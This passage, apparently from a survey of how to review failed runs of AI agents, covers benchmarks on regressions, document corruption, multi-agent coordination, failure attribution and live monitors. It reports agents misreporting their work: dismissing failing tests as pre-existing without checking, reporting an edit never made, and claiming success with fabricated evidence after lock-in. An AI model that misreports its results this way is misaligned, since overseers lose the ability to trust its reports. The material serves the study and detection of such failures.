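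The agents in FeatureArc rarely broke things that already worked. Among runs in which every stage had passed its tests for new behavior, 7.3% failed the corresponding tests of the whole feature at the end. Among runs whose finished feature worked, 3.3% had damaged other existing behavior. These results are consistent with the spoiled patches in Kim and colleagues' study, because FeatureArc's hidden tests run only at the end of a stage and cannot detect a correct fix that the agent wrote and then destroyed within that stage.

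The agents' own tests were part of the problem because they gave little reason to look back. In 713 cases, agents followed a failed stage by ending the next one with a passing test of their own, but the new behavior passed the hidden tests in only 24.5% of those cases. Some agents had misread the specification and written tests that expected the wrong result.

Agents also dismissed failures they did see. In 367 stages the agent's last test failed, and in 321 of these the agent said that the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before. It had run the same test on the code from the start of the stage to check this only 23 times. When an agent dismisses a failed test as an old problem, a reviewer can check whether the log contains a run of that test on the earlier code, as it should.

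### Damage that builds up in documents

Ledgers and recipes don't come with tests that can expose a regression, as code usually does. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measure damage to such documents without a reference answer by asking a model to make a reversible edit and then reverse it. In one task, the model splits an accounting ledger into files by expense type and then merges them back in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result has the same content as the original.

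The benchmark covers 52 fields, from accounting to music notation, and uses real documents. A program for each field reads the document's structure and compares the content. For a recipe, ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score and tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 grams lowers it a lot.

Each run consists of ten round trips, or 20 edits. These are the average scores for the three best of the 19 models:

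| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a sudden large loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55.2% |

The averages fall smoothly, but individual documents decline unevenly. For these three models, sudden losses of at least ten points in one round trip account for 81% to 86% of the total damage, while many round trips cause almost none. A reviewer who checks a random sample of edits could easily miss the one that caused the damage.

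These models lost about 25 points on a weighted score, which Laban and colleagues summarize as corrupting 25% of document content. This doesn't mean that a quarter of the text was wrong. The loss varies widely by field. In Python code, 17 of the 19 models preserved the content almost perfectly, scoring at least 98 after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields.

Longer documents degraded more. In a separate test with GPT-5.4, documents of about 1,000 tokens scored 91.4 after 20 edits, and those of about 10,000 tokens scored 59.9. The weaker models damaged documents mostly by deleting content, while the strongest more often introduced errors into it. A missing section is easier to notice than a changed number, so a quick look at the final document may be less reliable with a better model.

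The main experiment is harsher than much real office work. The models had no tools and rewrote the files in full. Each edit ran in a new session, so a model that received a damaged ledger had no earlier version to compare it with, unlike the agents in FeatureArc, which kept their whole session. Few users would reverse every edit they ask for. The score also does not show which half of a round trip caused an error.

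In a smaller test, four GPT models scored lower when they could read files, write files and run code in a basic scaffold than when they had no tools. GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3. Laban and colleagues note that a better scaffold might raise the scores. The newest models in the study date from spring 2026. Current models may well do less damage, since scores had been rising quickly, from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4.

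A reviewer can compare each saved version with the one before it and look for changes that nobody requested. For example, after an agent splits a ledger by type of expense, the number of entries and the total amount should stay the same. If the total has changed, the reviewer knows which edit to examine and can restore the undamaged version.

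## Checking coordination between agents and with people

Agents can also fail to make a requested change. A reviewer needs the messages as well as the files to find these omissions, because the request may appear only in the messages.

### Following a request to its effect

The reviewer traces each request, correction and handoff separately. For each one, the log should contain the original message, a reply from whoever has to act on it, and a resulting change to an artifact. It should also show that the person or agent who needed the change received it.

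Suppose three agents are preparing a sales report that a client wants by Friday. One collects data, one builds a forecast and one writes the document.

| Item | Owner | Due | Reply | Evidence of completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst asks for the March sales file | Data agent | Monday | "Uploading now" | File saved on Monday, and the analyst opened it |
| Client corrects the exchange rate in the forecast | Analyst | Wednesday | "Thanks, I'll update it" | None; the forecast has not changed since Tuesday |
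| Writer asks whether to use euros or dollars | Client | Wednesday | None | None; the writer chose dollars on Thursday |
| Analyst asks for a chart of the forecast | Writer | Thursday | "Done" | Chart saved on Thursday, built from Tuesday's forecast |

The exchange-rate correction is the dropped item. It has an owner, a due date and a friendly reply, but the forecast never changed. A reviewer who closed items as soon as the owner replied would miss it. The omission also caused an error in a later item, the chart, which the writer delivered on time but built from a forecast that still used the old rate.

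An agent may have a good reason to reject a correction, so an open item is not always a fault. The reviewer can close the item if the log contains that reason and the agent told the sender. A blank message, like the one the financial adviser sent Okonkwo, would not count as a reply.

Some requests fail before anyone can reply. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. It then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for an answer. A reviewer who compared the message's recipient with the intended one would find the mistake immediately.

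### A correction that no agent carried out

AI-scientist systems divide research among agents that plan, run experiments, review and write. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?*, tested whether three of these systems work better when the agents decide during the run who should act next. They compared each system's normal workflow with three versions, each of which added something to the one before. The tasks came from ResearchClawBench, which gives agents the question and data behind a real paper but withholds the paper. These are the mean scores:

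| Version | ARK | Agent Laboratory | EvoScientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal workflow | 16.7 | 5.5 | 16.0 |
| With messages between agents | 17.4 | 9.6 | 12.1 |
| Agents also choose who acts next | 18.4 | 12.1 | 18.5 |
| Contracts and checks added | 18.0 | 9.9 | 16.0 |

A contract states the goal of a task, the files the agent may read and change, and the output it must produce. A verifier then checks the saved files against the contract. The verifier's verdict goes into the next agent's prompt, but nothing forces that agent to act on it. The software logs every request, result, contract and verdict, so a reviewer can fill in most of a tracking table from the logs.

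Mean scores were lower with contracts and checks in all three systems. However, chance could explain these differences, because each system ran only once per task and version, on ten tasks for two of the systems and five for ARK.

Liu and colleagues inspected 1,181 excerpts from 60 runs to see how the agents passed work on. Each excerpt covers one hop, which is one agent's turn. In a physics run of EvoScientist with contracts and checks, the reviewer agent noticed that the report gave a standard error of 0.011, while the data gave 0.015. At hop 8, the planning agent blamed duplicated observations and proposed correcting the code and regenerating the results. But every call from hop 8 to hop 13 went to the planning agent, no scientific file changed, and the run ended at its limit of 14 hops.

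The planner's explanation fits the numbers. The standard error of a mean is s/√n, where s is the spread of the data and n is the number of observations. Counting every observation twice doubles n but leaves s almost unchanged, which divides the standard error by √2. That would reduce 0.015 to 0.0106, or 0.011 after rounding. Liu and colleagues did not recompute the result, so the cause is unconfirmed, but the agents apparently had a workable diagnosis and never used it.

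Another EvoScientist run on the same task, without contracts and checks, went better. The reviewer agent found that the report was only 39 bytes long, although the code, analyses and figures existed. The next call went to a debugging agent, which produced a 337-line report, and the log recorded ten changes to scientific files. A missing report is easier to repair than a faulty calculation, but the contrast suggests that a tracking table should also show whether each item reached an agent that could carry it out.

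The run with the repaired report scored 43.1, and the run with the uncorrected error scored 16.5. Liu and colleagues selected these cases to show how coordination can work or break down, and they warn that the cases do not show how often either happens or what caused the difference in scores.

Approval from a reviewer agent can also be misleading. In a neuroscience run, EvoScientist's own reviewer found the numbers and code consistent and gave the work 8 out of 10. The external grader, using different criteria, gave it 13.6 out of 100 because it lacked comparisons between laboratories and between sexes. A tracking table for this run would need to start from the task's requirements, since the agents never raised the missing comparisons.

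Wang and colleagues had a language model read 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems in full. It found that in 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. That last result partly reflects the sample, which contains only failures. If an agent had repaired the error, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out.

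### The MAST taxonomy

Tracking items works well for one run, but comparing hundreds of runs requires a shared set of labels. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) for this purpose in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. Six annotators read about 150 logs without a fixed list of failure types, described the problems they saw and grouped similar ones until they found no new types in further logs. Three annotators then labeled small batches independently, and the team revised the definitions where the labels differed.

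The result is 14 failure modes in three groups:

| Group | Share of failures | Modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Disobeying the task; disobeying an assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
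| Verification | 23.5% | Stopping too early; missing or incomplete verification; incorrect verification |

In the paper's example of a *system design* failure, two agents worked on a problem that had no solution as stated. One kept telling the other to continue, and neither had a rule for giving up.

In one *misalignment* failure, a supervisor agent asked a phone agent to log in to an account. The login required a phone number as the username, but the supervisor supplied an email address. The phone agent had access to the documentation but did not tell the supervisor about this requirement, and the supervisor did not ask. The supervisor gave up after several failed attempts.

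In one *verification* failure, a team repairing the web framework Flask reported an edit it had never made. Comparing the file before and after the supposed edit would have exposed the false report.

The annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, which corrects for chance agreement. This shows that trained people can apply the labels consistently, although the figure comes from only 15 logs and from annotators who had helped refine the definitions. The shares in the table cover 1,642 runs, most of them labeled by a language model whose agreement with the human labels was lower, at 0.77. In an earlier set of 210 runs, the shares were 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%. Because the shares depend on which systems and tasks a sample includes, they are not general rates for agent teams.

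Less of the middle group concerns coordination than its name suggests. Its most common mode, an agent acting against its own reasoning, accounts for 13.2% of all failures, and drifting from the task accounts for another 7.4%. An agent working alone can fail in either way. The other four modes, which involve a second party, make up about 12% of all failures.

A label also doesn't establish why a run failed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to successful and failed runs of agents doing diagnostic work. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 94% and 50%. Incorrect verification is clearly associated with failure, but a reviewer who found it in a failed run would still need to show that it contributed to that failure. Wang and colleagues make the related objection that such labels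 record a symptom but not where the error entered. Finding the responsible agent and step requires separate methods.

Other researchers have found that MAST does not suit every kind of team. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different people and keep private information. MAST's definitions of repeated steps, lost conversation history and restarted conversations assume a shared process, so these failures, as defined, do not arise in such teams. Other failures arise only when agents serve different people, and these have no counterpart in MAST. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a forecasting team failed by settling on a midpoint, which did not cleanly match any single MAST failure mode.

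*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied the MAST taxonomy to 881 runs on industrial maintenance tasks and let the labeling model propose up to two new failure modes per run. It reported 160 cases of ineffective error recovery and 122 of overstated completion. Overstated completion may partly be a new name for failures MAST already covers, since the Flask team also overstated what it had done and an existing MAST mode fits that run.

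The labels did help Patel and colleagues choose a change to their system. Agents failed to ask for clarification in about 10% of cases, so the researchers let the specialist agents ask the agent in charge questions. Task completion with Llama 4 Maverick rose from 59% to 66%. The evidence is limited to that one model, which also scored the runs.

### Teams and single agents on the same tasks

To find out how many failed team runs a single agent would have completed, reviewers need an experiment that gives a team and a single agent the same work, because reading the runs can't show this. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment, with 652 programming tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each task consists of two compatible features that usually require changes to overlapping code.

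In the team condition, two agents work on separate copies of the code, and each sees only its own feature. They can message each other at any time but cannot see each other's files. The grader then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. In the solo condition, one agent builds both features. Teams of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the solo rate.

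Messages took up as much as 20% of the agents' steps. They reduced merge conflicts, but removing the messaging tool did not significantly change success rates. When an agent included a plan in its first message, 29.4% of runs had a merge conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise. But agents can avoid a conflict just by agreeing on who edits which lines. In one failed run, the two agents divided the lines successfully but never discussed which parameter values their code should use.

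A reviewer should therefore check whether the agents agreed on how their work fits together, including names, values and formats. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed team runs by hand and sorted the causes into three types:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expectation about the partner | 42% | An agent hears exactly what its partner will add to a file, then proceeds as if that code will not exist |
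| Broken commitment | 32% | An agent promises a check at lines 100–104 and reports it done, but the merged code does not contain it |
| Failed communication | 26% | An agent asks which approach its partner prefers and gets no answer |

These percentages add up to 100, so the classification gave every failure in the sample a coordination cause. It has no category for an agent that coordinated well but wrote faulty code. Yet a single agent also failed about half of the tasks, so many of the team failures may have had as much to do with the difficulty of the programming as with coordination.

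Teams fell furthest behind single agents on tasks of medium difficulty. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents can spare effort for coordination on easy tasks but have less to spare as tasks get harder. But they measured difficulty by how often single agents failed, which explains part of the pattern. Single agents almost always fail on the hardest tasks, so teams cannot do much worse there.

Larger teams also did worse. On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent added its own feature, as in the main experiment, larger teams also had more work to get right. If features succeed independently, a 68.6% success rate for two implies about 83% for each, which would give 57% for three and 47% for four. The actual rates were lower, so the extra work could explain only part of the decline.

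CooperBench tests coordination under stricter conditions than human developers usually face, since developers on separate branches can normally read each other's code and test the merged version before they deliver it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, covers a wider range of teams. It compared a single agent with four team designs on six benchmarks, using the same tools and instructions and matched limits on total work. With up to nine models, this gave 260 combinations.

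The results depended strongly on the task. In financial analysis, a team with a coordinating agent averaged 63.1% accuracy, compared with 34.9% for the single agent, a relative gain of 80.8%. In the logs, team members researched different parts of the question in parallel, while the single agent worked through them one at a time. In a planning benchmark based on the game Minecraft, every team design did worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70%.

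One planning task was to craft a stone wall. A single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the wall. A team had one agent look up the recipe, another check the inventory and a third craft the wall. The lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent's job was necessary. A reviewer can look for this waste by asking whether each subtask produced something a later step needed.

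Kim and colleagues at Google conclude that adding agents tends to reduce performance once a single agent exceeds about 45% accuracy, but this doesn't always hold. On a benchmark of office tasks, single agents averaged 62.9%, while a team whose members talked directly to each other reached 66.4%.

They also report that independent agents, whose outputs the system simply joins together, amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the logs. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

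### How much failure comes from coordination

The two experiments allow a rough estimate. If F(team) and F(single) are the shares of tasks that a team and a single agent fail, then the share of team failures in excess of the single agent's is:

excess share = (F(team) − F(single)) / F(team)

| Tasks and team | Single agent fails | Team fails | Excess share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperBench, two agents | about 50% | about 75% | about one third |
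| Minecraft planning, with coordinator | 43.2% | 71.8% | 40% |
| Minecraft planning, independent agents | 43.2% | 83.0% | 48% |
| Office tasks, agents in direct contact | 37.1% | 33.6% | None |
| Financial analysis, with coordinator | 65.1% | 36.9% | None |

Where teams did worse than a single agent, their extra failures made up between a third and a half of all team failures. The single agent could have avoided a larger share, because a team may also solve some tasks that the single agent fails, and each of these offsets one new failure in the count.

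Poor communication accounts for only part of the excess. In CooperBench, no team member is given the description of its partner's feature. In the Google study, each team member gets fewer turns than the single agent because the limits are matched, and the independent agents never communicate. These disadvantages come from dividing the work, and better messages would remove only some of them.

Wang and colleagues traced each of their 95 failed runs back to the first fault and used a language model to categorize these faults. Only 11 were coordination faults, a category that covers messages, shared memory, delegation and handoffs. Ten of the 11 arose while the agents were still setting their goals and limits. Most of the other faults were wrong decisions or invented facts about the task itself. The model's confidence in its categories was high for fewer than half of the runs. A bad decision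 by a coordinating agent could also count as a fault about the task, even if an agent working alone would not have made it.

The comparisons used models from 2025, and stronger models may coordinate better. To repeat the comparison on a small scale for a failed run, a reviewer can give one agent the whole task several times, with all the team's information and the same total budget. If the single agent usually succeeds, dividing the work probably contributed to the failure. If it makes the same mistake as the team, the task's difficulty is the more likely cause.

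## Finding the step at which a run went wrong

A failed run often contains several errors, and the agent may have repaired most of them. To improve the agent, its developers need to know which error decided the outcome and how long the agent had to put it right. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, marked three points in each of 1,184 failed runs to find out:

- **The decisive error** is the error that, looking back over the whole run, determined its failure. It need not be the first error.
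- **Lock-in** is the step after which the annotators saw no recovery.
- **The first visible sign** is the first output showing that something is wrong. It can come before or after lock-in, and some runs never produce one.

### A change of directory that did nothing

In one of these runs, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing Git repository, a folder whose history the program Git tracks.

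1. At step 2, the agent ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing, and the agent assumed that it had worked. In fact the agent was still outside the repository. This was the decisive error.
2. At step 6, it set up a branch and began building the site in the wrong folder. This was lock-in, because it never went back to check where it was.
3. From step 7 to step 22, it wrote every page without seeing an error.
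4. At step 23, it tried to add the pages to the repository, and Git replied that the folder was "not a git repository". This was the first visible sign.

The window for repair was four steps (6 − 2), and the failure stayed hidden for another 17 (23 − 6).

The command that Zhao and colleagues say failed silently may have succeeded. If the search finds no repository, the rest of the command moves to the folder it is already in, which succeeds and prints nothing. A scaffold that watched for error codes would then have missed the problem, but printing the current folder would have exposed it.

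Git normally prints an error when someone runs the step 6 commands outside a repository, but the log in the paper shows no output. If the agent did receive that error, the first visible sign of the problem came 17 steps earlier than the paper reports.

### Early errors and late signs

The full study covers 1,794 runs on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, and 610 of those runs succeeded. Seven models each worked in three scaffolds (MiniSWE, OpenHands and Terminus 2), and success rates for the 21 combinations ranged from 19% to 45%. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people then checked each failed run and settled the labels. They agreed closely (weighted kappa of at least 0.94 for the three points), but some of that agreement may come from the draft if both people started from it.

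| Point in failed runs | Median step |
|---|---|
| Decisive error | 7 |
| Lock-in | about 12 |
| First visible sign | about 16 |
| End of the run | 27 |

The median window for repair was only one step, although the medians for the decisive error and lock-in are five steps apart. Both figures can be right, because the median of the differences need not equal the difference between the medians. Three invented runs show how:

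| Run | Decisive error | Lock-in | Window for repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Step 2 | Step 12 | 10 steps |
| B | Step 7 | Step 8 | 1 step |
| C | Step 12 | Step 13 | 1 step |
| Median | Step 7 | Step 12 | 1 step |

The real windows also varied widely. In 39.1% of failed runs, lock-in came at the same step as the decisive error, but in 43.9% the window was at least three steps, and in 239 runs it was more than ten. A developer who planned for a typical window of one step would overlook many runs in which there was time for a correction.

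Zhao and colleagues also report that visible signs appear about ten steps after the decisive error. This figure comes from comparing the median step of the error with the median step at which signs appear, and runs without a visible sign count only towards the median for the error.

The paper defines lock-in by what the agent did, not by what it could have done, although elsewhere it calls recovery after lock-in "impossible". In the website run, the agent could probably still have found the repository at step 10 and moved its pages there. An agent that checked its work more often would have had a longer window to recover from the same mistake.

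### What caused the decisive errors

| Cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| **Misuse of available information** | **57.9%** |
| Acting on an unverified assumption | 30.7% |
| Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Misreading output | 4.4% |
| Continuing despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| Acting before a basic check | 3.7% |
| **Lack of knowledge or skill** | **32.8%** |
| **Obstacles in the environment and other causes** | **9.4%** |

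In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder at a given location. It first tried "sudo", which runs commands with administrator rights, but "sudo" was not installed. Its next command created the folder without "sudo" and then used "sudo" to add a user group. This returned the same message, and the agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder. It eventually built everything in the wrong place.

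The output contradicted that conclusion. The agent had written the command so that its second part would run only if the first succeeded. The error about "sudo" therefore meant that the folder already existed.

Misuse of information was the largest group in all 21 combinations of model and scaffold, with shares from 44% to 80%. However, it is not always easy to distinguish from missing knowledge. An agent that did not know how chained commands work would also have misread this output, and an annotator who knows the answer can easily overestimate how clear the evidence was.

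### What agents did after lock-in

Only 18% of the failed runs ended soon after lock-in. Zhao and colleagues sorted the runs by what the agent mostly did in the remaining steps:

| Main behavior after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
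| Ran checks that could not change the result | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Fabricated success appeared in 26% of failed runs, including those where something else took up most of the remaining steps. In 84% of cases it began at or after lock-in, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that it is a response to failure, not a cause. The timing alone does not establish this, because an agent that starts inventing results has usually stopped looking for a repair, so the fabrication may itself mark the point of no recovery. The median fabrication began exactly at lock-in, which fits either explanation.

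Agents also recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs. Visible error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed runs before lock-in. Part of this gap may come from how responses were measured. A successful run has no lock-in, so its agent presumably had the whole run to respond, while half of the failed runs had locked in by about step 12.

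Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, and failed attempts took 12. Zhao and colleagues suggest limiting how long an agent spends on a repair. The study did not test such a limit, which would save steps but also cut off some slow recoveries.

### Catching a failure while it happens

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether a monitor could detect lock-in during a run. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the beginning of a run and asked it to judge whether lock-in had already occurred. The test used 2,659 partial logs from 300 failed and 300 successful runs.

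The monitor's alarms were usually correct, with a precision of 82%, but it missed most failures. Its recall was 18.2% when it was given only the task name and 28.8% when it was also given the core requirements. The median lead time was zero, and the monitor flagged at most 8.7% of failures before lock-in.

The requirements helped most with errors that look like normal work. Recall rose from 3% to 22% for ignored requirements and from 15% to 32% for false assumptions. It rose only from 38% to 42% for obstacles in the environment, which usually produce error messages. Human and automated reviewers therefore need the full task description next to the log. The precision figure depends on the test set, in which half of the runs failed. A larger share of the alarms would be false for an agent that fails less often.

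All seven of the agents' models date from 2025 (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2, Qwen3 Coder and Devstral 2), and newer agents may fail differently. *RoboARC* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,214 failed runs on simulated robot puzzles by seven agents from late 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Only 7% of these runs got past half of the task's stages. In a sample of failed runs where agents had only camera and sensor data and a single attempt, 53% were stuck on one step, meaning the agent spent at least a third of the run on it and failed three or more times. These failures were obvious as they happened, unlike the one in the website run. But the puzzles usually depend on one difficult movement, so the difference may come from the tasks rather than the newer models.

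### Asking a model which step was to blame

Reading every failed run by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate the search for the decisive error, a task they call failure attribution. The standard benchmark is Who&When, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents on research questions: 58 by Magentic-One, a hand-designed team, and 126 by CaptainAgent, which assembles a team for each question. For each run, people labeled the agent responsible for the failure and the earliest step whose correction would have prevented it.

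*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that the first methods named the right step in 25.5% of runs in one part of the benchmark and 8.8% in the other. On the easier test of naming only the agent, *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) counts an answer as correct if it picks the right agent, even at the wrong step.

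Newer models do better. In *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind *Failure as a Process*), GPT-5.5 scored 45.2% on the 126 CaptainAgent runs, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0% in repeated trials. Random guessing scored 11.9%. The models saw at most 1,500 characters of each step, so they may have lacked the evidence they needed in some runs.

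Some of the remaining errors may lie in the labels. Wang and colleagues, whose study of 95 failed team runs is discussed under coordination, searched the Who&When logs for crashes. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter had stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The benchmark's labels attribute 21 of those 25 failures to an agent other than the one the filter stopped. That agent may have made a mistake earlier, but the label omits the crash that ended the run.

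High accuracy can also come from the way a benchmark is built. Naagarajan and Streif found that always picking the last step was correct in 67% to 96% of cases in their data. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes a similar shortcut in runs where researchers had inserted an error. In one group of these runs, the agent wrote no reasoning after the inserted error, so picking the last step with reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time. A method should therefore have to beat such rules before its score counts as evidence that it can identify where a run went wrong.

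Many failures may have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif examined 596 failed customer service runs in τ-bench and looked for the first database change after which the correct final state could no longer be reached. They found one in only 66 runs (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent stopped before finishing, while the goal was still reachable. By convention, the label for those runs marks the point where the agent gave up, usually at or near the end. Requiring that the correct state be unreachable is much stricter than lock-in, which requires only that the agent did not recover.

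### Where the error entered

The step to correct can also differ from the step where the error began. Wang and colleagues compared the first fault they had traced with the step humans had labeled as the error in 88 Who&When runs. The two matched in 40 runs. In 37, the first fault came earlier, by a median of three steps, usually because the plan or a list of facts already contained a wrong assumption that the agent acted on at the labeled step. In the other 11, it came later, mostly because the agents had repaired the labeled error and then failed for another reason.

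The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run. This broadly agrees with the coding study, where decisive errors also came early.

Wang and colleagues also judged which safeguards could have observed each fault and acted on it:

| Safeguard | Share of failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored | 74% |
| Goals and limits fixed at the start | 67% |
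| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% |
| A rule for stopping stalled runs | 40% |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38% |

Restoring the agent's state to just before the fault would have been enough to fix 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

A language model made these estimates from the logs, and the team has not yet measured how well people agree with it. Nobody reran the agents with the safeguards in place. The 74% is how often a judge could have found contrary evidence, but a real judge might overlook it too, and the agents might ignore the warning.

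### Comparing failed and successful runs

An agent that fails a task will often pass it on another attempt. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran a GPT-5 agent ten times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks but all ten times on only 36%. About 42% of the tasks therefore had both failed and successful runs that a reviewer could compare.

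The reviewer compares the runs step by step and looks for the first difference that affects the outcome. Suppose the reviewer repeats the website task ten times. In five runs the agent prints its current folder before it starts building, and all five pass. In the other five it does not, and four fail. The missing check is a good candidate for the cause. One pair of runs would be much weaker evidence, because two runs usually differ in dozens of ways.

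Even a consistent difference may not be the cause. A more careful agent might print its folder and also test its pages, and the tests might explain its success. Unclear instructions can also produce the difference if the agent interprets the task differently across runs. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the OSWorld instructions to state the success criteria, the share of tasks that GPT-5 passed three times out of three rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. In such cases, a reviewer who blamed a step would be faulting the agent for a reasonable guess.

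The team also tested whether the lessons from such comparisons were right. A model reviewed several runs of a task, with their outcomes, and wrote a plan for the next attempts. After two rounds, the share of tasks on which GPT-5 succeeded in all three attempts rose from 57.6% to 65.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's share fell from 67.3% to 63.2% after the first round and ended at 66.2%. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect that the reviewing model missed changes that Claude made through code, so its explanations for those runs were incomplete.

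Comparison also fails when an agent never passes the task, since there is no successful run to compare with the failed ones. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), which looks for failures in how agents manage their context, compares runs first. If the evidence is still unclear, it keeps everything before the suspect step fixed, changes the model's input at that step and samples its response again.

### Changing the step and running again

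All methods that only read finished logs are subject to hindsight bias, because a reviewer who knows that a run failed will look for a mistake and can nearly always find one. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a reviewer cannot tell from a log alone whether an error caused the failure or merely occurred in the same run. To find out, an evaluator has to go back to the suspect step, change it and let the agent continue.

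*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) gives an example from coding. At turn 6, an agent fixed a parameter check but made a typo in the error message, and the hidden tests failed. The researchers returned to turn 6 and let the agent try again. It wrote a slightly different edit with the correct message, continued from there and passed.

A single rerun can mislead, because the agent might have succeeded on a second try anyway. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, control for this with a placebo. They restore the environment to the state just before the chosen step, replace the agent's action and let the same agent continue five times. They then do the same with the original action, and subtract:

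effect of the change = success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action

When runs were restarted at a random step with the original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without this placebo as a comparison, a useless diagnosis could have received credit for those successes.

Their benchmark simulates the back office of an online shop. In one run of 44 steps, the agent had to refund a customer for late deliveries and send an email about it. The automatic check found only one fault, a missing or incomplete email. Canale and Soulis asked 13 models to choose one step and a replacement action:

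| Proposed change | Success after the change | Success with the original action | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: rewrite the email (seven models) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 points |
| Step 43: rewrite the email (two models) | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 points |
| Step 34: look up an order (two models) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 points |
| Step 34: look up a different order (one model) | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 points |
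| Step 42: change the amount of a refund (one model) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 points |

The placebo results also help locate the fault. The agent succeeded three times when the researchers replayed only the refund at step 42, which let it write a new email, and once when they replayed the original email at step 43. The proposed change at step 42 did harm, probably because it replaced a correct refund with a wrong one.

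With only five continuations, a difference such as 3 to 0 could be chance. If the effect at step 34 is real, the run had at least two steps where a single change could have fixed it, and a benchmark that accepts only one step as correct would have marked one of them wrong. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that their test finds a change that works, which may not be at the step where the problem began.

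Across 62 failures, the highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points on average, but the 13 models' scores were too close for the study to rank them reliably. Forcing GPT-6.1 Sol to change the last step cut its score from 45.2 to 28.1 points, although choosing the last step is a shortcut that works on some labeled benchmarks.

Canale and Soulis also let five models supervise runs live and replace one action before it took effect. The best supervisor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, intervened in 59 of the 62 failing runs and in only 2 of 25 successful ones, and it raised the success rate of the failing runs by 45.5 percentage points. It did far better than the monitor in the coding study, but under easier conditions. The supervisor had information about the task, it had to decide only before irreversible actions, and the failures came from small models that made the same kind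 of mistake repeatedly.

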